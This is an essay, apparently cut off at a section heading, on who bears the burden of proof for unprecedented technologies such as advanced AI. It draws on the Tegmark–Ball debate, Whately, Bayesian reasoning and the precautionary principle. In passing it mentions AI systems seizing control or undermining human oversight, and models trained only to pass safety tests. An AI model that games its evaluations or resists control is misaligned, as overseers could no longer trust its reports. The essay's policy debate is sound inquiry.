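# The burden of proof for technologies and agents without precedent

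## What a burden of proof is, and what is missing when there is no precedent

A burden of proof is a duty to support a claim, and if the support falls short, the other side prevails. Courts have the most developed rules about who bears the burden, but the question also comes up whenever someone proposes to build something unprecedented that others think could do grave harm. Biologists faced it in the 1970s, when they began moving genes between species, and physicists faced it when they planned particle colliders that would reach new energies. It is now most contentious in artificial intelligence (AI), where several companies are trying to build systems that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. Either those who fear a disaster have to show that it is coming, or the builders have to show that it is not, or the idea of a burden is poorly suited to the problem.

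In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, called for a prohibition on "superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. The next month, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), the podcast host Liron Shapira brought together Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's co-founder, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the US government's AI Action Plan. Tegmark wanted AI companies, like drug companies, to bring quantitative evidence to independent experts before they sell anything. "It's the company's obligation to demonstrate that they meet the standards," he said. Ball argued that any top-down regulatory system has enormous costs, so whoever proposes one carries "a high burden of proof". He had not seen persuasive evidence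 of a mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. When Tegmark pointed out that heads of AI companies speak of substantial risks, Ball answered that he couldn't "prove a negative", so nobody honest could put the chance at zero.

### Burdens and standards in court

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for the judge to let the case go ahead. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury deciding the case. An abstract from the US Office of Justice Programs compares each duty to a box that a party has to fill with evidence. The size of the box is the standard of proof, and the burden of persuasion has three possible standards. The lowest is a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the claim is more likely true than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is higher, and proof beyond a reasonable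 doubt, the criminal standard, is the highest. Courts give no official number for reasonable doubt, though lawyers often put the standard at around 90% or higher. Rules of law also determine which party has each burden, and one party can have both.

People who argue about new technologies tend to focus on who bears the burden of proof and neglect how much proof is required, which can matter more. If the builder bears the burden but only has to meet the ordinary civil standard, a machine with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe passes, because it is more likely safe than not. If critics bear the burden but need only the level of suspicion that lets a police officer stop someone in the street, they could halt a great many harmless projects. Tegmark's "demonstrate" and Ball's "high" don't specify how much proof is enough, although Tegmark partly did so when he mentioned numerical limits on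 aircraft failures and reactor meltdowns.

Courts set a high standard of proof in criminal cases because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one, and they accept more of the second mistake to make fewer of the first. The burden of proof decides a case only when the evidence falls short of the standard, and evidence about something nobody has built before will usually fall short.

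### Whately's presumption for what exists

A presumption is what people take as true, or carry on doing, until someone meets the burden against it. Modern discussions of it outside the law usually start from *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828), by the English logician and clergyman Richard Whately. In the 1836 edition, Whately insisted that a presumption is not a probability. A court that presumes a prisoner innocent requires the accusers to make their case, and releases the prisoner if they fail. It does not suppose that most prisoners are innocent, and it does not take this prisoner's innocence for granted, or it would have to release the prisoner at once. Whately described a presumption as "such a pre-occupation of the ground" as holds until somebody brings a sufficient reason against it. He compared the side that has it to troops in a fortress, who may be strong enough to hold the walls but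 still lose if they forget their advantage and march out to fight in the open.

Whately gave this advantage to every existing institution. He reasoned that a change is not a good in itself, so whoever wants one should show cause. He allowed that most institutions might well be improvable, but held that a critic has to show that a better arrangement is possible, not just point to an inconvenience in the present one. He gave the same advantage to prevailing opinion. Christianity's preachers had to prove their claims when the religion was new, but the burden passed to those who denied them once it was established.

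One presumption can cancel another, which matters a good deal for new technology. Whately imagined a reformer who wants to abolish a restriction. Opponents will say that whoever asks for a change should justify it. The reformer can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must prove it necessary.

Whately's rule favours the status quo but doesn't specify which status quo counts, so both Tegmark and Ball can claim the presumption in their 2025 debate. Tegmark can claim it for the world as it stands, because superintelligence would be about as large a change as anyone has ever proposed. Ball can claim it for existing law and for liberty, because a ban would have been a new restriction in a country where companies did not yet need a licence to release an AI system. Tegmark can answer that requiring proof of safety is itself an existing institution, for drugs and aircraft.

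Walker, in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof* (1975), found the same looseness in Whately's own examples. Whately's church had long baptised infants, so he told its critics to prove that the practice was an innovation. Roman Catholic tradition was also very old, yet he put the burden on its defenders, because he presumed that Scripture would contain any essential doctrine. Walker concluded that Whately had built the system to protect his own beliefs. That motive is hard to establish, and Whately could say that he had merely used a different baseline in each case. But the choice of baseline determined who had the burden, and he gave no general rule for choosing it. Walker's remedy was to ask what a particular audience already believes, and to accept that on some questions both sides carry a burden. This helps a speaker who wants to persuade that audience, but it is less useful to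 someone deciding whether to switch on a machine.

Whately noticed one disadvantage of holding the presumption. People who grow up with an established religion may never ask why they should believe it, and so have no reasons ready when someone objects. The same could easily happen to a company building a new technology, since it has less reason to collect evidence of safety if nobody asks for it.

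### Asserting something and doing something

In these disputes, "burden of proof" refers to two different obligations. Someone who makes a claim must give reasons for it, and someone who wants to act, or to stop others from acting, must justify doing so. The first is roughly the burden as Bodlović (2020) broadly defines it, a party's obligation to support a position once an opponent challenges it. Bodlović also distinguishes cognitive presumptions, which concern what to believe, from practical ones, which concern what to do, and argues that they involve different conceptions of the burden.

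Evidence too weak to support an assertion can still justify some actions. A tenant who notices a faint smell in a stairwell cannot yet assert that there is a gas leak, but would be right to stop a neighbour from lighting a cigarette. The same smell would not justify demanding that the city demolish the building. Whether it justifies an action depends on how much harm the action would do if there is no leak, and how much harm could follow from ignoring the smell if there is one.

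The burdens also differ in what happens when nobody meets them. If neither side can support its assertion, a listener can suspend judgement, and a speaker can weaken "it will" to "it might". A decision can't be avoided in the same way, because the builder either goes ahead or does not, and waiting for better evidence means choosing not to go ahead for now.

Ball's complaint that he had seen no persuasive account of extinction is about what to believe. His demand that would-be regulators meet a high burden is about what people may do, as is Tegmark's demand on companies. People can hold any combination of views on these two questions. Someone might think that nobody has come close to showing that superintelligence would be fatal and still want it banned because the stakes are so large. Someone else might find disaster fairly likely and oppose a ban because it would leave the research to one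 government-approved monopoly, a danger that Ball raised. So "you have not proved it is dangerous" does not establish "we may build it" without a further premise about what people may do when they do not know. The precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has established the harm, supplies one such premise.

### When an absence of evidence counts

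The argument from ignorance is the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. The name probably goes back to John Locke in the late seventeenth century. In a dispute over a new technology, one side may conclude that it is safe because nobody has shown that it is dangerous, while the other concludes that it is dangerous because nobody has shown that it is safe. An acquittal does not make this mistake, because it is a decision about what to do with the defendant, and a juror may vote for it while still suspecting guilt.

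Ball's remark about proving a negative is weaker than it sounds. Euclid proved a negative when he showed that there is no largest prime number. Outside mathematics, nobody proves any claim with complete certainty, positive or negative, so Ball's remark is an objection to a standard of certainty that Tegmark had not asked for. Elsewhere in the debate, Ball made the better point that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, for instance that the turbines' chemistry meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. It is unclear what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything.

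Failing to find evidence of something is good evidence that it isn't there when the search would probably have turned something up. Suppose that a new product has a 20% chance of containing a serious hazard. This is the prior, the probability given to a claim before counting the new evidence. A laboratory then runs a test that would reveal the hazard 90% of the time if it were there and that never raises a false alarm, and the test finds nothing.

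In a group of 1,000 such products, 200 would have the hazard, and the test would catch 180 of them and miss 20. The 800 harmless products would all pass. Of the 820 products with clean results, 20 would be hazardous, or about 2.4%. A test that revealed the hazard only 5% of the time would catch 10 of the 200 and miss 190, so 190 of the 990 products with clean results would be hazardous, or about 19%. Laboratories using either test could truthfully report that they found no evidence of danger, but a clean result from the second test would barely lower the probability of a hazard from the initial 20%.

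The likelihood ratio puts this into a single number. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A hazardous product passes the good test 10% of the time and a harmless one always does, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.1. For the poor test it is 0.95. The rule for using it is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

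A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.1, the ratio for the good test, gives 0.025, which is the 2.4% above. Multiplying by 0.95, the ratio for the poor test, gives about 0.24, which is the 19%. A ratio of 1 would change nothing. It takes 45 clean results from poor tests to match one from the good test, and only if the tests miss things independently. If they all miss the same things, the 45 results are worth little more than one.

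By the same arithmetic, if sabotage would make a plot more probable, its absence must make a plot less probable, even if only slightly. Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, reasoned the opposite way in February 1942, when he told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage on the west coast was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". The lack of sabotage was only weak evidence of innocence, because a very patient conspiracy would also have kept quiet, but it could not be evidence of guilt.

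### What a first case lacks

For a new drug, the 20% in the example might come from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred among past cases of a chosen kind. If 200 of the last 1,000 compounds proved toxic, 20% is a sensible place to start. The chosen set of past cases is called the reference class. The choice can change the estimate, because all compounds, compounds from one chemical family, and compounds from one company may have different rates of toxicity. People argue about reference classes even when the records are good.

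The first member of a kind has no record of its own. Statisticians can produce an estimate from zero past cases, but it depends heavily on their assumptions. Otherwise people rely on judgement, and their judgements can differ widely. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if companies could go on launching systems without anything like drug approval. Ball put the chance that AI would seize control and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. He later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious, according to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* (2025), a rebroadcast of the debate. If we nevertheless treat both figures as priors for the same hazard, the strong evidence of a clean result from the good test above would lower Ball's 0.01% to 0.001% and Tegmark's 90% to 47%, which should still terrify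 him.

A well-tested theory can substitute for a missing record. Nobody had landed on the Moon before 1969, but engineers could calculate the spacecraft's path with a theory of motion that astronomers had been checking for almost three centuries. Advanced AI has no comparable theory. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of losing control of AI as nascent at best, with no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on tests of their models' behaviour, but Cotra explains that training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. In the terms of the worked example, nobody knows whether a clean result comes from the 90% test or the 5% test, and it is hard to find out without a theory of how such systems behave.

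A first case also lacks a settled custom about who must prove what. Ball described the usual American sequence, in which people build a technology, gain experience with it, sue over the harms that appear, and only later turn the lessons into standards. Tegmark agreed that this had worked for cars, where deaths came first and seat belts followed, but he thought it could not work for anything like a hydrogen bomb, where one mistake is too many. Ball conceded that lawsuits deal badly with damages larger than any company could pay. Such customs grow out of earlier cases, so a first case has to borrow one from another technology. Ball would borrow from computers, the internet and software, which developers could release without asking anyone, while Tegmark would borrow from medicines, which need permission before release.

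## The view that those who predict disaster must prove it

When Dean Ball asked would-be regulators to meet a high burden of proof, he was defending the common view that people may build a new thing until somebody shows that it is dangerous. There are three independent arguments for this view. The first concerns how much evidence a startling prediction needs before anyone should believe it. The second concerns what a government may do to citizens who reasonably doubt the prediction. The third is that nobody can foresee what a radically new technology will do, so predictions of disaster deserve no special weight.

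### Startling claims need strong evidence

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume discussed how to judge a witness's report that a dead man has come back to life. He recommended comparing the chance that the man really rose with the chance that the witness is lying or mistaken, and rejecting the less likely explanation. This test nearly always leads us to reject the report, because witnesses are often wrong and in all our experience the dead stay dead. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the idea its familiar wording, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", in the television series *Cosmos* (1980).

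The slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. To bring a claim from a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an even chance, the evidence must be about 1,000 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. For a claim that starts at 1 in 5, the evidence need only be 4 times more probable. So hardly anyone rejects the slogan, but people disagree about which claims are extraordinary.

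In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) applied this view to a prediction behind many warnings of AI catastrophe: AI systems will learn to improve themselves, their progress will accelerate, and they will soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early and influential writers on extinction from AI, relied on this prediction. They argued that a system that pulled ahead within days or months could take control before anyone reacted, whereas slower progress would give rivals time to keep up and everyone else time to notice problems.

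Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior. He thinks the claim about growth in intelligence is extraordinary because the growth has to be both very fast and sustained. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen, and approaches infinity at eighteen. Curves like that can fit the data for a long time and then stop fitting. Thorstad gives the example of a famous 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept growing in the same way, but the population that year is a little over eight billion.

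Thorstad gives four more reasons to expect a slowdown:

- Good ideas get harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One slow step can hold up everything else. If engineers made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but could not hurry the rest, the whole process would run only ten times faster.
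- Energy, factories and the laws of physics all set limits.
- Computing power buys less than people assume. Programs for chess, Go and weather prediction improved along a roughly straight line while the computing power behind them grew exponentially.

Thorstad also found the arguments for explosive growth weak. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that small differences in the ability to design things lead to large differences in what people design, and compared Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Bostrom had assumed that AI gets easier to improve as it gets better, because capacity had been doubling every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. But the effort had grown, and economists found that keeping up the historical pace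 of improvement in computer chips took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that the advocates have not met the burden of proof, and that people should give the hypothesis little credence until they do.

The demand for extraordinary evidence applies to optimists as well. Someone who is certain that a machine far cleverer than any person would stay obedient may also be making an extraordinary claim. Thorstad's argument places the burden of proof on pessimists only if their prediction starts from a very low prior probability, and he doesn't say how low it is.

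### Whether explosive progress is extraordinary

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, accepted the slogan but denied that it weighs heavily against forecasts of advanced AI. He meant AI that could do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. His own first reaction to forecasts that it would arrive this century was that they were too wild. He suspected that such reactions usually come from a simple way of looking at the subject that makes the claim seem unlikely. For instance, a founder's expectation of building the next Google seems unlikely to be met because perhaps millions of startups never came close. So he went through several simple views of AI and asked how much evidence each would require of him.

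Counting centuries was the least favourable way to look at Karnofsky's claim that this century has a 15–30% chance of being the most important. Humanity might have 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and most of them can't be the most important. He argued for starting at about 1 in 1,000, because a civilisation that is going to spread across the galaxy will probably begin doing so fairly early in its history. That left a gap of roughly a hundredfold. He thought other unusual features of the present helped close it, such as a world economy that has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

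Karnofsky's estimates need much less evidence from another starting point. A report from his foundation described an observer who knows only how long people have been trying to build human-level AI, how much effort they have put in, and that they have not yet succeeded. If the attempt began in 1956, the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made, so even this observer can't dismiss the possibility of success. The report's best guesses for the probability of success were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. For the kind of AI he was forecasting, Karnofsky's own estimates were more than 10%, about 50% and about two-thirds by the same dates. By the odds rule, getting from the report's figures to his takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for 2036, 7 for 2060 and 8 for 2100.

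That burden is light, but it applies to a different claim from the one Thorstad attacked. AI could automate research without becoming a thousand times more intelligent than people, and either could happen without a disaster. Karnofsky thought it at least 50% likely that humans would stop being the main force in world events soon after such AI arrived, but AI with unintended goals was only one of the ways he thought this could happen. A sceptic can therefore grant that the technology may well come this century and still ask for evidence that it would be fatal.

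A reader commenting on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, questioned the low prior more directly. The reader argued that economic growth has been accelerating over the very long run, so it is not extraordinary to predict that it will keep accelerating. Karnofsky cites a projection of this kind, in which growth becomes explosive between 2043 and 2065. The population model that reached infinity in 2026 is a good reason to distrust such projections. But explosive growth would continue the pattern of the last ten thousand years, even though it would break with the last two hundred, when the world economy grew by a few per cent a year. If we look only at those two hundred years, we assume that the recent past is the right guide, and Whately's rule had the same problem with the status quo.

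The same reader pointed out that progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. Suppose that an AI system does the research to improve itself, that the first doubling of its ability takes 12 months, and that each doubling lets it do twice as much research per month. If each later doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and ten doublings, which make a thousandfold gain, take under four years. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and all ten take about 113 years. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so we can't tell from Thorstad's drug figures which case AI resembles. He acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already allow for diminishing returns.

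His chess figures also depend on how skill is measured. On the usual rating scale, every 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in those odds.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments behind it and is less open to the objections. This seems right for the objection about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of AI research became instantaneous, the speed-up would be at most tenfold by Thorstad's arithmetic, but that would still fit a decade of research into a year.

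OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) now provides some direct evidence from the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. When given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported uneven results. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model.

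A success rate that doubles in seven months is good evidence that AI can take over much of AI research, and some evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis. It is much weaker evidence for the strong version, because we would see the same figures in 2026 if progress were about to stall. We would expect these failures from a bottleneck, though agents may soon overcome this one.

Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, discussed similar evidence in a note on a chart from Anthropic, another leading AI company. He warned against assuming that delegating tasks means automating them, that automating tasks means automating a whole process, and that this leads to faster progress and an explosion. Anthropic's chart still showed 0% at the highest level of automation. He added that AI already wrote nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they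 still needed engineers and released software only moderately faster.

Expert opinion has moved too. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026, after a period of scepticism the year before. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, admitted that his explanation of the earlier gloom about AI might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. A prediction is hard to call extraordinary when so many informed people expect it to come true, though opinion that shifts this much in a year could shift back. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observed that each of the main predictions combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. The 2026 evidence supports the direction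 better than the most extreme speeds, so a very low prior is still defensible for the strong versions of these predictions, but the weak versions no longer look extraordinary.

Some of the people who build a technology also predict danger from it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. At the same time, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the acceleration was creating new dangers, and called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Outsiders can't measure this acceleration themselves, so if the burden of proof falls on them, they have to rely on whatever evidence the companies choose to publish.

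### Restricting freedom on a disputed estimate

Someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely might still deny that a government may act on that belief. Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the note above, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". By that principle, a government that restricts the open release of AI models must justify itself to the people and companies that would have benefited, whereas someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby need not justify them, because readers can ignore them. The government can't justify the restriction by citing a forecaster who put the risk at 10% unless the forecaster can explain where that number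 came from.

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify an estimate of extinction risk from AI to a sceptic, and they think all three fail. The first is induction from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough for selling insurance. They argue that no past cases are similar enough to extinction caused by AI to support an estimate.

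The second is deduction from a trusted model. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids in a similar way. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate how often large ones happen, and physicists can estimate how big an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this comparison is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would lose control.

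That leaves personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a long forecasting tournament, estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' reasons and found much the same speculation that anyone might offer. They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very rare dangers.

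A reader of the essay added that even a reliable probability of doom would not show how much a particular law would lower it. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect them, then estimate how much a deflection programme would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

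Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters could also be underestimating the risk, but they leave that possibility aside. Campaigners are using high estimates to argue for limits on freedom, so those estimates need defending. "The burden of evidence is thus asymmetric," they write. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if people someday used them to argue for restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the burden on whoever asks for restrictions, which at present means the pessimists.

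They reject restrictions on AI development, but they accept policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Protecting hospitals' computers from attack would be an example, since human criminals already attack them. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and they think forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, can be useful.

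They later broadened their case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and announced a book for 2027. More surprisingly, Narayanan wrote in his note on the Anthropic chart that self-improvement with no people in the loop was "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than computing power or superintelligence. A rule against it would restrict companies before any disaster had happened. He defends such a rule without giving any probability of extinction, arguing that people need enough points of contact with the process to oversee it.

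### Whether leaving the risk in place needs a justification too

Another reader of the 2024 essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a confident claim about a future they consider unpredictable. They also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

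A government that allows a dangerous project exposes people who never agreed to the danger and who may reasonably reject the belief that the project is safe. If the government owes the company an explanation for stopping the project, then by the same principle it seems to owe those people an explanation for allowing it.

A liberal can answer that forcing people to do something differs from failing to protect them. Without that distinction, the government would have to account for every hazard anyone could imagine, including the alien invasion that Narayanan and Kapoor mention. This is a good answer for hazards that nobody is creating, but it is less convincing when a company is creating the hazard on purpose and the state is helping. Courts enforce the company's contracts, police protect its buildings, and limited liability caps what its shareholders can lose if it harms other people.

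Justifying a restriction doesn't require a numerical estimate of the risk. A reasonable person can easily reject the claim that there is a 10% chance of extinction, but would find it much harder to deny that nobody knows how large the risk is and that some of the people building the technology consider it serious. If Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the estimates succeeds, it strengthens the claim that nobody knows how large the risk is.

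The more people would have to give up under a restriction, the less such a statement can justify it. It could probably justify making companies report dangerous behaviour in their systems. It is a much weaker basis for banning a technology that might cure diseases, since nobody knows the size of many other risks either. So the political argument works best against restrictions that would make people give up a lot and whose supporters have little to offer except a probability, but it doesn't establish a general presumption in favour of building.

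### Nobody predicted the effects of printing

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that both optimists and pessimists overrate their ability to see ahead. He points out that when fire, printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had any real idea what they would bring. The printing press made the scientific revolution possible, but it also helped to bring about religious wars and spread the writings of Hitler and Lenin. Cowen says that anyone replaying history would still choose to have it.

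Cowen argues that it is easier to destroy than to create, and easier to describe destruction than to describe how a complicated society will adapt. People who spend a long time reasoning about the distant future therefore tend to talk themselves into pessimism. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He still favours practical work on making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

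He anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He replied that people face radical uncertainty whether or not they build AI, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so they may as well get something in return. He also thought that if the United States waited, China would build the technology instead, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation.

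The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle. More helped found the modern transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to extend human abilities. He holds that the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so anyone who wants to restrict it bears the burden of proof. Under his principle, they must count the benefits people would lose without the technology, and should consider restrictions only when the possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable.

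More is right that delay can kill people too. Some people die waiting for a medicine that arrives ten years late, and regulators seldom get the blame. But More requires a reasonable probability of harm. If nobody can estimate that probability for an unprecedented technology, nobody can show that it is high enough, and the builder wins by default. That rule is tolerable when the first accidents are small and people can learn from them, but it is a poor one if the first serious accident could be too severe to recover from. Ball's preference for building first and setting standards later has the same weakness.

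### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%. He thought that things might well turn out fine, but that uncertainty was no reason to expect it. He had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three readings. To test the first two, he imagined that astronomers had spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth.

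On the first reading, we should start from a very low probability of human extinction, because things rarely kill off humanity, and raise it only if someone gives us a strong reason. But that record would be little comfort if an alien starship were approaching Earth, since none ever has before. Someone could say that no major invention has ever wiped out humanity, and Alexander could answer that more intelligent species of early human have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones. Cowen offered no reason to prefer the first comparison.

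On the second reading, extinction is one of many possible outcomes, and if there are a hundred, each has a probability of about 1%. The aliens might kill everyone, but they might also be scientists, missionaries or traders, or be long dead. Alexander replied that the outcomes on such a list needn't be equally likely or equally specific. By splitting "the aliens are missionaries" into fifty religions, we could make extinction look as unlikely as we pleased without learning anything about the ship.

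The third reading is that a scenario has zero probability until somebody proves it, which is the argument from ignorance. Alexander compared it with the early days of Covid-19, when, as he tells it, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans. Nobody had yet done the studies, and there was no evidence that it couldn't spread that way either. The virus turned out to spread easily.

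Alexander is persuasive about all three readings, though less so when he adds that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it 50%, a rule with well-known problems. But he overlooks Cowen's point about choice, which is that the world is about to become dangerous and unpredictable anyway, so AI should be compared with the other possible futures rather than with a safe present. That argument can hold even if extinction is likely, provided that holding back is no better.

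But Cowen needs forecasts to make this comparison. He predicts that AI will bring immense benefits, that it could prolong American dominance, that China would go ahead alone and that cooperation would fail. If radical agnosticism rules out confident forecasts of extinction, it should rule out confidence in these as well, and if Cowen can still make rough judgements about them, so can the pessimists about AI. He could fairly say that the behaviour of governments is more familiar than that of superintelligent machines. That would be a reason to trust some forecasts more than others, and we would then have to examine the pessimists' forecasts one by one.

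Cowen accepts that people can predict the short-term effects of a new technology, though imperfectly. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, pointed out that this is a large concession. Engineers can tell in advance that a particular reactor design might melt down, even though nobody could have foreseen everything that nuclear power would do to politics. Some warnings about AI are also short-term predictions, about what a system might do soon after its makers switch it on. Cowen's historical examples give no reason to dismiss those warnings, though they are a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know what AI will have done to society in a century.

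Cowen said in an interview in the magazine *The Point* that he had "never been convinced" that AI would rise up and destroy the world, according to Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*.

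## The view that those who build the new thing must prove it safe

When Max Tegmark asked AI companies to show that their products are safe before selling them, he extended a rule that environmentalists and lawyers had developed mainly for pollution and chemicals. They had noticed that protection often comes too late if it has to wait for proof of harm, so they wanted inconclusive evidence to count against the builder.

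### From Jonas to Wingspread

The German philosopher Hans Jonas defended an early version of this rule in a 1979 book, later translated as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Modern technology can affect everyone who will ever live, and Jonas argued that people deciding about it should give more weight to predictions of doom than to predictions of bliss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes this as his "heuristic of fear". He reasoned that people may gamble with what belongs to them, but nobody has the right to risk humanity's existence, however attractive the possible benefit.

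Someone who always gives more weight to frightening evidence than to reassuring evidence will end up with a distorted picture of the world, and may do harm because of it. The rule is easier to defend as a guide to action than as a guide to belief. If a virus scanner blocks a harmless program, the owner is inconvenienced, but if it lets a malicious one through, the owner may lose everything on the computer. The owner can sensibly choose a strict setting without believing that most of the blocked programs are viruses. Scientists usually design their tests to avoid false alarms, because a false finding can mislead other researchers for years, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a substance may have good reason to prefer false alarms to missed dangers.

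Governments adopted a limited form of the idea at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and issued a stronger statement. It called for precautionary measures even when cause and effect were not fully established, and it put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

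These two documents are the usual examples of the weak and strong precautionary principles. The weak principle rules out one bad excuse for inaction but doesn't require any particular action. Even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong principle, accepts the weak one and calls it a truism. Under the strong principle, regulation is the default response to a serious threat unless the builder shows that the risk is acceptable.

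*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) is the fullest legal defence of the strong form. Noah Sachs, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks the Wingspread statement goes too far by covering any threat of harm. He limits the principle to serious threats and excludes activities for which there is no credible evidence of a risk. Critics of an activity therefore still have the small burden of producing enough evidence to make the threat credible. The builder then has both of the burdens that lawyers distinguish, producing evidence about the risk and persuading the authority that decides.

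Sachs leaves the standard of proof to legislators. They might require a builder to show that the product poses no substantial risk to health, that its benefits exceed its risks, or merely that it complies with a list of safety rules. The strictness of the principle therefore depends on which standard they choose.

### Why the burden should fall on builders

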